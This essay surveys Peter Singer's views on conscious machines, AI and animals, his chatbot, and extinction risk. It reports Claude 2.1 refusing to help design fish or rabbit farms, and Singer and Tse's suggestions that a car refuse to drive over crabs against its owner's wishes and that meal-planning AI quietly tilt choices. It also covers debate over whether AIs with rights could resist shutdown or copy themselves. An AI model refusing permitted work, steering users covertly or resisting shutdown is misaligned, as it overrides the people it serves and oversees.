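# Peter Singer on the moral status of AI and the risk of human extinction

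## Singer's ethics and his case for counting conscious machines

Peter Singer (born 1946) is an Australian moral philosopher. He is best known for *Animal Liberation* (1975), a founding text of the modern animal movement, and for arguing that people in rich countries ought to give far more to the very poor. He became professor of bioethics at Princeton University in 1999 and has since retired. Artificial intelligence is a side interest of his, but since 2009 he has asked whether a conscious machine would matter morally, how AI affects animals, and how much effort should go into preventing human extinction. He approaches these questions with a moral theory he developed with animals and poor strangers in mind.

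### The moral theory

Singer is a utilitarian. He told the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast *Mindscape* in April 2026 that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and that only the well-being of sentient beings is good in itself. He values freedom, knowledge and justice only as means to that end. Sentience here means the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Singer thinks it determines who has moral status, meaning whose interests count for their own sake when we decide what to do. In *Animal Liberation* he argues that kicking a stone along the road does it no wrong because it cannot suffer, whereas a mouse can suffer and so has an interest in not being kicked.

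Singer applies the principle of equal consideration to any being that has interests, which means giving similar interests the same weight no matter whose they are. Giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species is speciesism, which he regards as a prejudice of the same kind as racism. The principle does not require treating everyone alike. Singer told Carroll that some animals may be less able than humans to suffer or to enjoy life, and that in a sense they then matter less. But the difference has to lie in what the being can experience. Its ancestry is irrelevant and, on the face of it, what it is made of is irrelevant too.

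For much of his career Singer was a preference utilitarian, someone who thinks the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. He took this view from R. M. Hare, his teacher at Oxford, who held that moral thinking means putting oneself in other people's positions and taking on their wants. Because people sometimes want things out of ignorance or rage, Hare counted only the preferences they would have if they were calm and fully informed. But if only rational preferences count, one has to ask what it is rational to want. Singer came to agree with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who argued that happiness is good in itself and that the other things people want for their own sake are not. Singer changed his position in the early 2010s and defended the new one with the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek in *The Point of View of the Universe*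 (2014). He now calls himself a hedonistic utilitarian, someone who thinks the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering for all sentient beings.

Singer's move from preference to hedonistic utilitarianism makes less difference to the moral status of machines than one might expect. A preference utilitarian might wonder whether a machine that pursues goals tenaciously but feels nothing has preferences that someone ought to satisfy. A hedonist can say flatly that it does not. But Singer could exclude such a machine even before he changed his theory, because he had already tied interests to sentience in 1975.

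Three other features of Singer's theory matter for his views on AI and the future. He simply adds up welfare, so four happy people count for twice as much as two equally happy people. He also suspects that pain weighs more than pleasure. He asks audiences whether they would accept an hour of their greatest pain in exchange for an hour of the greatest pleasure they have ever felt, and he told Carroll that most decline. Finally, he distrusts moral intuitions because evolution, culture and religion shaped them for purposes other than finding the truth. He would therefore give little weight to a mere feeling that a machine could never matter.

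Singer's writing on poverty helped inspire effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Its members compare problems partly by tractability, meaning how far extra money or effort can be expected to reduce them. Some put existential risk first, often because they accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Existential risk is the risk that Earth-originating intelligent life will go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential.

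### The 2009 essay

Singer took up the subject of machines in December 2009, in a newspaper essay with Agata Sagan, an independent researcher in Warsaw. It ran in several countries under different headlines, *Rights for robots?* among them. The essay starts with the robots of the day. In the full text that the Taipei Times printed, the first example is a "carebot" for elderly and disabled people, which had asked a woman with short-term memory loss whether she would like some ice cream. Singer and Sagan raise a few domestic worries, such as what happens to a child whose robot babysitter cannot feel empathy, then ask a question that they call more ominous: will humans have to defend their civilization against intelligent machines of their own making?

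They take this seriously. They mention people who expected superhuman AI by 2070, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly design more intelligent machines. They also mention a panel that the leading American AI association had set up to study loss of human control, and they ask whether it is time to think about precautions. But they write that the more realistic worry for the time being is "not that robots will harm us, but that we will harm them".

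Robots are property, but Singer and Sagan suggest that the human brain is just a very complex machine, so a sufficiently complex robot might also come to have feelings. The only nonhuman sentient beings that humans have dealt with so far are animals, and that history gives no reason to be confident that people would take a robot's feelings into account. Singer and Sagan also cite the cognitive scientist Steve Torrance, who observed that powerful technologies such as cars and phones tend to spread quickly and without control. If conscious robots spread that way before most people saw them as members of the moral community, they would be mistreated on a large scale.

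This argument generalizes from a single case, though an enormous one. Singer told Carroll that he estimates factory farms hold something like 200 billion vertebrates a year, including fish. But the comparison may mislead, because a talking machine, unlike a pig, can protest in English. In the mid-1990s, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all, yet well-educated colleagues kept telling her, unprompted, that it would be wrong to unplug it. People may be too generous to machines that feel nothing, and Singer and Sagan do not weigh the harm that mistake could do.

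Singer and Sagan acknowledge that the hard part is telling real consciousness from imitation. They propose looking at how the robot came to be programmed. If the designers wrote the code to provide only the appearance of consciousness, we would have no reason to believe that the robot was conscious. If instead they gave it human-like capacities that "might incidentally give rise to consciousness", we would have good reason to think that it was. They say the movement for robot rights would begin at that point.

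The first half of this test is sensible, because an imitation is no evidence of the real thing when imitation was the whole aim. The second half is weaker, because capacities that might produce consciousness count as a good reason to believe a machine is conscious. That is a big step, and justifying it would take a theory of which capacities produce consciousness, which the essay doesn't offer.

Others had raised the question before Singer and Sagan. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, traces it back through the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1964 about the "civil rights of robots", and Michael Scriven, who in 1960 proposed teaching a robot English, teaching it not to lie, and then asking it whether it had feelings. Looking at a machine's design is a clear improvement on Scriven's test. Harris also quotes the *Guardian* version of the essay, in which Singer and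 Sagan say that if we develop super-intelligent machines, they will have rights that need protection too. He searched 270 academic publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities and found that 80 percent mentioned animals and about 40 percent contained the name Singer.

### Smith and Bryson

Wesley J. Smith, a lawyer who writes on bioethics, objected at once. Smith (2009) argued that a robot would only be a computer with very sophisticated software, which, like a toaster, could be damaged but not harmed. Unlike humans, he said, robots would not be alive or have free will, and any morality they displayed would come from their programmers. A machine that increased its own processing power would, in his view, become more sophisticated but not sentient. Smith defends what he calls human exceptionalism, a hierarchy of moral worth with humans at the top, and he saw talk of robot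 rights as another attempt to dismantle it.

Singer and Sagan replied in "No Rights for Robots? Never?", published in the June/July 2010 issue of the humanist magazine *Free Inquiry*. Smith quotes much of the reply in *Singer Versus Smith on “Robot Rights” and Human Exceptionalism*. They ask how Smith could know that it will never happen. They object that he appeals to the fact that we are alive without explaining what separates living things from nonliving ones, and they add that scientists may one day build a living organism. They think his confidence rests on denying that the brain could be merely a very complex machine, and that this denial rests on a religious view. If life began with chance interactions of molecules and then evolved, they find it hard to see why no machine could, in principle, be conscious.

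Singer and Sagan have the stronger argument about the word "never". Smith names things that humans have and asserts that machines will always lack them, without showing that feeling depends on any of them. But Singer and Sagan should not have attributed his view to religion. Smith protested that he had not mentioned religion, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth has made a secular case that consciousness requires a living body. In his reply, Smith also makes a better argument than his original ones. He says that machines that seem conscious will not arise through natural selection, but will be designed by people, most likely to mimic consciousness. By Singer and Sagan's own test, we would have no reason to believe that a machine designed for that purpose is conscious.

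Bryson (2010) raises a different objection in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, and it has aged better. She argues that it would be wrong to build robots to which we owe personhood. (By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she insists that nobody be dehumanised in the process.) She thinks a suffering robot is technically unlikely, but her case does not depend on machine feeling being impossible. Humans decide what a robot wants. It can be frustrated only if someone gives it goals it cannot meet, and it can mind frustration only if someone programs it to find frustration distressing. Builders therefore have a duty to make robots to which their owners owe nothing. They should back up a robot's memory continuously elsewhere and mass-produce its body, so that no one ever hesitates to save a human rather than a robot from a burning building.

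Bryson also considers harms that Singer and Sagan leave out. People who give time and affection to a machine have less to give one another, and a company can escape its own responsibility by blaming its robot. She is suspicious of the assumption in debates over animal rights that consciousness automatically brings obligations. Here she disagrees with Singer, who holds that a conscious being's pain matters morally in itself. But the two positions on what to build are compatible, since Singer and Sagan describe what we would owe a sentient robot if one existed, and Bryson advises against making one. Her advice depends on builders knowing how to avoid making a sentient robot, but they would not have planned feelings that arise "incidentally".

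### What Singer has said since

In a May 2023 interview with the broadcaster ABC, Singer said that ChatGPT only appears to be conscious. He has kept his 2009 view of what would follow if a machine really were conscious. In an undated talk for the video publisher Big Think, he bases a robot's moral status on its level of awareness. A robot that fetches things on command, and whose workings we understand, would have no moral status. A robot with the awareness of a pig should have the rights of a pig, which he adds that we violate every day on a massive scale. Robots with our own level of awareness should have the same rights as we do, and he says that not being biological would not justify denying them those rights.

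He returned to the theme in *Are we prepared for AI to become conscious?*, a Big Think talk published in October 2025. The footage may be older, since whole sentences match an earlier Big Think clip on AI and animals, the subject of a paper he co-wrote in 2022. Singer thinks that developing artificial general intelligence will quite likely produce a conscious being at some point. If neurons can give rise to consciousness, he sees no reason in principle why silicon chips could not. He points out that humans already create vast numbers of conscious beings by breeding animals, and have mostly exploited them. If we made machines that were more like nonhuman animals, he argues, we ought to treat them much better than we now treat animals, whose treatment he also wants to change.

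In the talk, Singer also suggests something close to Bryson's advice. Developers who come close to creating a conscious machine might see that they would have to give it rights, and stop just short. Or they might stop at a neutral, "sort of blah" state of consciousness without pleasure or pain, and such a being might have no interests that we need to worry about. Under Singer's hedonism, experience matters only if it feels good or bad, though he sometimes says more loosely that any being with conscious experience matters. For machines that can feel pleasure or pain, he wants governments to set standards, as they should for animal welfare, with advice from committees of AI experts, neuroscientists, philosophers and lawyers. He guesses that such committees might be working around the middle of the century.

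Singer says less about how to tell whether a machine is conscious. In the earlier clip he asks how we can distinguish a conscious machine from one that mimics consciousness, but he doesn't answer, so the 2009 test remains his most definite proposal.

### The test and language models

What follows is analysis, not Singer's own view. The test fits a machine whose behaviour programmers wrote line by line, because one could read their intentions off the code. To build a language model, engineers instead write a learning procedure and run it on an enormous quantity of human text, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts that text well. The engineers did not set out to fake an inner life or copy the capacities of the human mind one by one, so the model falls between the two cases that Singer and Sagan describe.

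The first half of the test is still somewhat useful. People constantly write about their pains and hopes, so a model that has learned to continue human writing will talk about pains and hopes whether or not it has any. What it says about them is therefore close to worthless as evidence, and Scriven's idea of asking the robot fails. Animals are a much easier case. Singer's argument that they feel pain rests on their behaviour, their nervous systems, which are like ours, and our shared evolutionary origin, and they did not learn their behaviour from human descriptions of pain. A language model learned its behaviour from human writing, and it has neither a nervous system like ours nor a shared evolutionary origin to support the claim that it feels pain.

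Developers then train the model to have a particular character, which can include a way of talking about itself. Anthropic, for example, trains its model Claude on a document stating that Claude's moral status is uncertain. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, calls Anthropic's reasoning circular because Claude's expressions of uncertainty about its own status are a predictable result of the training and "not evidence of anything". He is right about that, and Singer and Sagan would have had to agree. But if a company trained its model to deny all feeling, the denials would be just as uninformative.

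The problem is in the second half of the test. Learning to predict human text might incidentally produce some of the capacities on which consciousness depends. The designers' intentions do not settle whether it has, because that depends on what happens inside the model. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argues that growing evidence has made it untenable to dismiss the possibility that the leading systems are conscious. Even if he is right, Singer and Sagan's test gives no verdict, because a possibility that cannot be dismissed is more than the "no reason" of their first case and less than the "good reason" of their second. A utilitarian could weigh a machine's possible suffering by its probability, but the history of the programming does not provide that probability.

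### The dispute in 2026

By 2026 the argument had moved from hypothetical robots to company policy and law. In January Anthropic published Claude's constitution, the training document that Suleyman objects to. In it the company says it is not sure whether Claude is a "moral patient" (a being with moral status) but thinks the question is live enough to call for caution. Suleyman, writing in September, replies that AIs are not conscious, that consciousness very likely depends on biology, and that a system that believes it has rights may be impossible to control. In *The Rights Monster*, a working paper from November, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) do not rule out artificial consciousness, but they argue that current networks are unlikely to have it and that personhood would in any case require a unified consciousness that endures over time and has strongly good and bad experiences. In his summary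 of the paper, *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) adds that AIs with the vote could copy themselves and soon outnumber human voters. Much of this is compatible with Singer's principle, which concerns whether a being's suffering counts, not whether it may vote or own a company. A pig is not a person on Hoel and Aguirre's terms, but Singer still counts its pain. Hoel and Aguirre also recommend building networks with minimal capacity for consciousness, which is a new form of Bryson's advice. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Heather Alexander and the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2026) dispute Suleyman's claim about control. They argue that under United States law even an AI with a right to continued existence could be subject to a mandatory off-switch, provided that the shutdown is reversible and preserves the system's weights and state.

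## AI's effects on animals, and the Peter Singer chatbot

AI already affects billions of animals, whether or not conscious machines ever exist. Singer and Yip Fai Tse, then a researcher at Princeton, argue in *AI ethics* (2022) that animals matter morally at least to some degree, that AI systems affect them on a huge scale, and that the field of AI ethics therefore has to include them. The first premise is much weaker than Singer's own view. Someone who thinks that a pig's pain counts for a tenth as much as a person's can still accept the argument.

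The paper, published in July 2022, was Singer's first academic paper on AI to appear in a journal. Tse announced it as Singer's first on AI, but Singer had already written about AI in the 2009 essay with Sagan and another essay from 2016. *Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, 2022), which Singer co-authored, had appeared online as a preprint that February.

### The gap in AI ethics

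Singer and Tse searched for university courses on AI or computer ethics and found 71 whose materials they could assess. One touched on AI in wildlife preservation, though not on the welfare of individual animals. The other 70 did not discuss AI's effects on animals. The search covered only English and Chinese syllabuses, and no Chinese course made its materials available, so the results are weak evidence about courses in the rest of the world. Of 68 statements of AI principles from companies, governments and other institutions, only 2 arguably included animals, because they mentioned "sentient beings". About a fifth of the 68 gave humans a central place or implied that only humans matter. Among hundreds of papers, Singer and Tse found four that discussed the ethics of AI's effects on animals in general terms.

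Singer and Tse also noticed that the rights of possibly sentient AI get some discussion, while animals get almost none. In *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, the slides for a July 2023 talk, they go further and say that people mention the welfare of conscious machines, which are still hypothetical, "far more often" than that of animals. By then they had enlarged their survey, and found discussion of animals in none of 77 courses, 7 of more than 200 papers and books, and 1 of 72 statements, which came from the government of Serbia. They give no count for machines, so the comparison rests on their general impression of the literature. It is compatible with Harris's finding that most publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities mention animals, because a writer can use animals to argue about robots without asking how robots affect animals.

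### Farms, cars and crabs

Some AI systems are designed to deal with animals, especially in factory farms. The software can track an animal's temperature, voice, weight and growth, and prescribe medicine, extra feed or killing. Its makers can argue that the animals benefit, because the software catches disease early and, unlike some farm workers, is never sadistic. Singer and Tse accept that this is possible. But producers compete on cost, so a farmer who can monitor health more closely will probably crowd in more animals. The slides give the precedent of drugs that let farmers keep chickens at high density without losing many to disease.

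Singer judges outcomes by total welfare, so the number of animals matters as well as how much each one suffers. If AI cut each animal's suffering by a tenth, but cheaper meat raised the number of animals by 15 percent, total suffering would rise by 3.5 percent. Singer and Tse have no figures of this kind. They conclude that companies that make factory farming more resilient act unethically, but that conclusion depends on a forecast about the market.

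Self-driving cars affect animals without anyone intending it. Singer and Tse cite an estimate that vehicles kill between 89 and 340 million birds a year on US roads. Human drivers have some excuse because they often cannot react in time, but a car with good cameras and fast software could brake or swerve sooner. Singer and Tse think it would be indefensible for a manufacturer not to use this ability to protect animals when doing so would burden people little. In 2022 they found cars that could detect dogs, cats or large animals such as moose, but no sign that anyone had designed a car to protect other animals. The slides offer a commercial explanation: hitting a dog damages the company's image and hitting a moose damages the car, but hitting a squirrel costs the company nothing.

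The hardest case in the paper concerns crabs, tens of millions of which cross roads during seasonal migrations on Christmas Island and in places in Cuba and Colombia. A short drive can kill or injure hundreds. Singer and Tse allow that one may be less confident that crabs are sentient than that birds are, but they still think the number of crabs is sufficient reason for a self-driving car to refuse to drive over them, whatever the law says. They concede that few people would buy a car that won't go where they want, so scrupulous manufacturers would lose out to careless ones and the animals would be no better off. They conclude that AI ethics cannot get too far ahead of what customers will accept, and that the industry should start with animals that are easy to identify.

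Other systems affect animals indirectly. A video site's recommendation software may encourage people to film animal cruelty by promoting clips of it. Indirect effects can also be good. Software that predicts whether a chemical is toxic could replace painful tests, for which the European Union used roughly 850,000 animals in the latest year on record. Singer and Tse urge AI researchers to work on such replacements. They also welcome AI that makes plant-based and cultivated meat cheaper and better.

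Singer and Tse's main recommendation is that developers build AI systems that detect and record the harm they do to animals, because animals cannot report it themselves. If a household robot injures a mouse while nobody is watching, only the robot's own records could reveal it. They want these reports to go beyond the company, to regulators, animal protection groups and scientists. They also want officials to audit factory farms unannounced, and independent experts, rather than farm owners, to judge the welfare data that AI collects. The weak point is detection. Designers would have to foresee the harms, and experts would have to keep reviewing footage and other data for harms that nobody foresaw, which is a lot to expect from a company with no commercial reason to look for them.

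### What the paper has to do with alignment

Tse, who posts as Fai, shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 12 July 2022. The comments under his post, *AI ethics* (2022), were friendly, and Paolo Bova called the paper exactly what the field had been missing. A year later, Vasco Grilo wondered whether ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, should also assess how much weight the models give to animals' welfare.

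The paper got a cooler reception on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI catastrophe. A user called RobertM commented on Tse's post there, *Peter Singer's first published piece on AI* (2022), asking how the paper was relevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals. He thought it did not engage with the field's core concerns and left out the biggest effect a misaligned AI would have on animals, which is to wipe them all out. Tse replied that he and Singer had avoided anything futuristic to stay close to ordinary AI ethics and to suit their funders at Princeton. In his own view, an AI that serves only human interests is not really aligned. He also said that most animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, so extinction could be good for them, and that a misaligned AI might create more suffering than extinction would remove. The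 paper makes neither of these last two claims.

RobertM answered that most people working on alignment would already want a good outcome to include animals. That may be true, but what they want does not determine what a system learns. The end of the paper addresses this problem, and is more relevant than RobertM allowed. It argues that if developers reward a system for doing what people approve of, it will learn speciesism without anyone programming it in, because most people approve of eating factory-farmed meat. If designers write moral principles into the system instead, they will probably choose mainstream ones. Singer and Tse tried Delphi, a research prototype trained on 1.7 million examples of human moral judgement. It rated killing a dog as wrong and killing a pig as okay. Another LessWrong user, Shiroe, went further and wrote that an "aligned" AI "may be worse than useless", depending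 on who does the aligning.

Singer has since said, in a podcast remark quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The real AI nightmare* (2024), that a benevolent superintelligence might sometimes give animals' interests more weight than ours, and that this would still be a good outcome. *AI Alignment* (2025), which Singer co-wrote with Tse, Moret and colleagues, makes a far more modest proposal. They argue that we should prevent harm to animals when doing so has no significant cost, and that developers should therefore give AI systems at least a basic concern for animal welfare. In a 2026 reply to Coghlan and Parker, listed on PhilPeople, they explain that the word "basic" reflected pragmatic constraints, not a limit in principle.

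### Testing language models

In *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (2024), Ghose, Tse and colleagues, including Singer, tried to measure how much consideration language models give to animals. They wrote 24 questions and requests, such as "Is it okay to eat {animal}s?", and filled in each of 17 animals. They put every version to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 from eight perspectives, including the model's default, utilitarianism, public opinion and the animal's own point of view, which produced 3,264 answers per model. GPT-4 then graded each answer from 0 to 100 on how truthful it was about the way people treat the animal and, separately, on how considerate it was of the animal's perspective. When GPT-4 answered that experimenting on dogs was a complex issue on which opinions vary, the answer scored 85 for truthfulness and 50 for consideration.

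The table gives some of GPT-4's average consideration scores. "Human-centred" is the view that animals matter only as far as they are useful to people.

| Animal | Average of six ethical perspectives | Public opinion | Human-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 88 | 92 | 51 |
| Cow | 73 | 54 | 2 |
| Chicken | 72 | 57 | 3 |
| Pig | 70 | 45 | 4 |
| Shrimp | 67 | 23 | 3 |

Both models were less favourable to commonly farmed vertebrates than to cats, dogs, dolphins and monkeys, and even less favourable to invertebrates. Answers also depended on how a request was worded. Claude 2.1 said that eating chickens was not okay, but supplied chicken recipes when asked. It refused to help design a fish farm or a rabbit farm, but agreed to help with farms for chickens and pigs.

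The recipes are better evidence than the scores. GPT-4 graded its own answers as well as Claude's, and it had to simulate a shrimp's perspective to do so. If it had absorbed a human preference for dogs, that preference could have affected the grades too. Ghose and colleagues acknowledge the problem and present the system as a prototype. When they repeated the grading, most answers got the same score, but a biased grader can also be consistent. A later study reduced the problem a little by using three models from different companies as judges. According to Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases*, that study also found that models mimic the human bias between species.

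Singer and Tse described newer tests in *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025), an article in the magazine Nautilus. In October 2023 they had asked models about the ethics of a farmer who poisons his neighbour's farm animals. Unless the animals were dogs or cats, GPT-4 usually discussed the harm to the neighbour and ignored the harm to the animals. In November 2025 ChatGPT's answer about fish included their suffering and death among the issues. Singer and Tse also asked GPT-5.1, then a new model, for the ten most pressing ethical issues in the world. It included animal welfare in 6 of 10 runs and never put it in the top three. With only ten runs, the true rate of inclusion could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths. The models still gave recipes for any animal except cats and dogs.

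The article also gives some support to the 2022 forecast about farms, because Singer and Tse report that some AI companies advertise that their products let farmers house more animals per square metre. They worry that if machines ran the whole farm, nobody might be liable for neglect, because the British Animal Welfare Act makes it an offence for "a person" to neglect an animal in his or her care.

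Wesley J. Smith, who had attacked the 2009 essay, also attacked this one. Humanize's *Peter Singer Decries AI “Speciesism”* reprints his reply from National Review. Smith says Singer is upset because AI describes the legal status of animals accurately, when Singer thinks it "should regurgitate his ideological obsessions instead". Smith argues that this would make AI untrustworthy and biased against humans. He says he wants to learn how to grill a steak, and that anyone who wants an account of animal rights can ask a chatbot for one.

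Smith is largely right about the law. A legal tool that denied that animals are property would mislead its users, though a good one would add that the European Union and several countries also recognise animals as sentient. His case is weaker on the top-ten list, because any answer is a moral judgement, including one that leaves animals out. Smith himself is unsure whether animal welfare belongs in the top ten. The models aren't neutral about recipes either, since they already make an exception for cats and dogs.

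Singer and Tse do not want household robots to impose vegan meals, because that would interfere with families' autonomy and people would soon stop buying the robots. But they think AI that helps plan meals for schools or hospitals should "try to tilt the balance to some degree". A company that did this quietly would be steering people towards a moral view that many of them reject. Openly mentioning animal suffering when someone asks for advice is much easier to defend.

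### How the chatbot works

Smith also suggested that if Singer wanted a non-speciesist AI, he should develop one. Singer had already done so with Peter Singer AI, or PSai, which grew out of his work with Tse and with Sankalpa Ghose, who led the 2024 paper. *Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025) traces the chatbot to a conference on AI and animals that Singer and Tse organised at Princeton in October 2023. There, Singer mentioned a colleague's remark that people might one day have AI versions of themselves. By the end of the conference, Ghose had made a simple AI version of Singer and handed Singer his phone to try it. Singer later told the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) that he constantly gets emails asking for his views and that the chatbot lets him reach more people. His Australian publisher worries that it will reduce book sales.

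When a user asks a question, the software searches a library of Singer's writings and interview transcripts for relevant passages. It then gives these passages and the question to a language model, which writes the reply. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Further instructions set the chatbot's tone, favoured topics and safety limits. The model also draws on the rest of its training, so a reply can mix Singer's arguments with commonplace ideas that he never wrote.

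Singer reviewed sample conversations. Ghose, in *Is that what I think like?*, recalls that Singer found the answers accurate but thought his own writing more direct, and objected to "delves", a word he says he never uses. (The announcement that went out under Singer's name invites readers to "delve into" animal rights.)

Singer announced the chatbot on 29 July 2024 in *Introducing Peter Singer AI*, giving paying subscribers to his newsletter two weeks of exclusive testing. Ghose and colleagues date the public release to fall 2024. By December, users in 100 countries had exchanged more than 70,000 messages with the chatbot. It reached a wider audience in April 2025, when Stephanie Convery tested it for the Guardian.

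### The roundworm interview

The Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry, who has known Singer for decades, interviewed the chatbot on 1 December 2024. He asked whether, as a precaution, we should halt or at least strictly scrutinise experiments on *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long roundworm that meets some scientific criteria for sentience. The chatbot's output cited the precautionary principle and favoured scrutiny without necessarily stopping research. Häyry objected that this principle requires experimenters to prove that their work is safe. The chatbot's reply accepted his definition, then went back to weighing benefits against harms. Häyry also pointed out that scientists expose the worms to smells the worms avoid, which he said we may not do to people. The chatbot's reply described this as an important question about consistency.

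Singer thought the chatbot got nothing really wrong but was less ready than he is to state a firm opinion or argue back. He would have said that a being with only a few hundred neurons is unlikely to feel pain, though nobody can be certain. He would also have disputed the claim about smells, because farting in public is not a crime. He was puzzled that the chatbot had brought up the precautionary principle, which for a utilitarian is only a reminder that people give too little weight to small risks of disaster, not an independent principle. The transcript suggests that the chatbot took the idea from Häyry's first question, which contained the words "in the name of precaution".

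Ghose says he chose the mildness, instructing the chatbot to be "excellent, friendly and efficient" at all times. He worries that a bolder version would be easier to prompt into controversial statements that Singer would not make. He compares the chatbot to a portrait, which shows its subject from one angle. In *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, Singer (2025) defends the mild default because he speaks more bluntly to a colleague than to a high school student, and the chatbot usually has no information about which of them is using it.

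The philosopher Nigel Warburton makes the opposite complaint in *The Peter Singer chatbot*, published in The New European. He praises the chatbot's short, clear explanations of utilitarianism but finds it more hectoring than Singer. It kept steering him towards veganism and ended an answer about meat by asking whether he had thought of changing his diet. It also switched between speaking as Singer and speaking about him. Häyry and Warburton may well be describing the same habit. The chatbot ends almost every reply with a question, which feels pushy, and then accepts whatever the user says, which feels evasive. Singer's announcement had promised the Socratic method, but the chatbot doesn't use its questions as Socrates did, to show people that they are contradicting themselves.

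Häyry (2025), in *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, asks whether Singer's published work supports more precaution than he now accepts, so that the chatbot might be right in that sense and Singer wrong. Singer replies that he can always say his past writings were mistaken and explain why, and that readers are free to prefer the chatbot's answer. He adds that the chatbot makes any shift in his views more transparent. That would be true if its answers came only from his writings, but in this interview Häyry had suggested the caution to the chatbot, which had instructions to be friendly. Its answer is therefore poor evidence of what Singer's books imply about roundworms.

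## How bad extinction would be, and whether machine successors would change that

Singer and Tse kept anything futuristic out of their 2022 paper, but Singer had written about human extinction before. In August 2013 he posted an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum with the philosopher Nick Beckstead and Matt Wage, a former student of Singer's. *Preventing human extinction* (Beckstead, Singer and Wage 2013) does not mention AI by name. It discusses asteroids at some length, then lists bio-engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and "dangerous future technologies".

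### The 2013 essay

They weigh a risk by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. They write that no sane person would ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of a nuclear meltdown. They put the odds of an extinction-sized asteroid this century at around one in a million, so whether that risk deserves attention depends heavily on how bad extinction would be.

Billions of people would probably die painfully, but Beckstead and colleagues think the loss of all future generations would be by far the worst part. Their example is the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago, which many scientists believe brought our ancestors close to extinction. If it had killed them all, the some 3,000 generations and 100 billion people who came after would never have lived. They call the death and suffering at the time trivial compared with the loss of all those lives and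 everything humanity has achieved. Extinction now could be a far greater loss, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

The expected loss from a risk of extinction depends almost entirely on how many future people one counts. About 7 billion people were alive in 2013, so an asteroid with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would cause 7,000 expected deaths. Counting another 100 billion future lives would add 100,000 to the expected loss. The philosopher Émile Torres, in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), cites a much larger estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan assumed a stable population for ten million years and 100-year lifespans, and arrived at 500 trillion future people. Using that figure, the expected loss from the same asteroid is 500 million lives.

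The idea goes back to the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the first catastrophe. Some people who count future people do not accept the conclusion effective altruists have drawn from this, that reducing extinction risk is uniquely cost-effective. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that it is not, at least in standard population models.

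Beckstead and colleagues make a claim about how bad extinction would be, but they say they will not address how high a priority preventing it should be, or whether reducing the risk conflicts with ordinary humanitarian goals. They allow that the best way to reduce the risk might be to improve the lives of people alive today.

### Whether existing can be a benefit

A reader on the Forum objected that future generations do not exist yet and so "have nothing to lose", since someone who is never conceived is none the worse for it. Beckstead and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that causing someone to exist can harm them, as when a woman conceives a child she knows will suffer from several painful diseases and die very young. Every child runs some risk of a miserable life. If existence could never benefit a child, nothing good for the child could outweigh that risk, and it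 would seem wrong to have children at all. Beckstead and colleagues reject that conclusion, which the philosopher David Benatar accepts, and infer that existence can be a benefit.

This is a good argument against one version of the opposing view, but another version avoids it. A couple might think that they may have a child because its probable happiness makes up for the risk of misery, and also think that they would pass up nothing of moral importance by staying childless. On this view, happiness can offset a risk without being a reason to create anybody. The essay moves from the claim that it is "not bad" to have happy children to the claim that it is good to ensure that our descendants exist. The argument supports the first claim, but someone who holds the couple's view can accept that claim and reject the second. Only the second makes extinction a loss on the scale of the Toba example.

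Singer had offered more support two years earlier. In *Taking Life*, a chapter of his textbook *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) compares two views a utilitarian might hold. On the total view, we should maximise total welfare, even if that means creating new beings. On the prior existence view, we should do the best we can for those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide.

Singer tests these views on a case from Parfit. A pregnant woman refuses to take a harmless pill that would spare her child a serious disability. A second woman refuses to wait three months before conceiving, though waiting would let her have a child without that disability. Most of us would say both acted wrongly. But if the second woman had waited, she would have had a different child. The child she did have has a life worth living and can't complain that she harmed it, so the prior existence view has trouble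 explaining what she did wrong.

Singer makes the same point about climate change. If we go on burning cheap fuel, people some centuries from now will have much worse lives than people would have under a greener policy. They will also be different people, because a policy that large changes who meets whom and who has children together. Singer thinks, surely correctly, that we would still have done wrong even if we left them a document explaining that they owe us their existence.

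These cases seriously weaken the prior existence view, but they don't establish the total view. In each of them somebody will exist either way, and the question is whether they will be better or worse off, whereas extinction would leave nobody. One can believe that if we have descendants, we should have the happier ones, without believing that more happy people are better than fewer.

Singer has never been sure of the total view. In *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2019), he recalled that he had published a defence of an alternative in the 1970s but more or less dropped it after Parfit's "devastating" criticism. He is sympathetic to the total view because it is consistent and he has nothing better. It implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population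 with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Singer is inclined to say that we may have to accept this.

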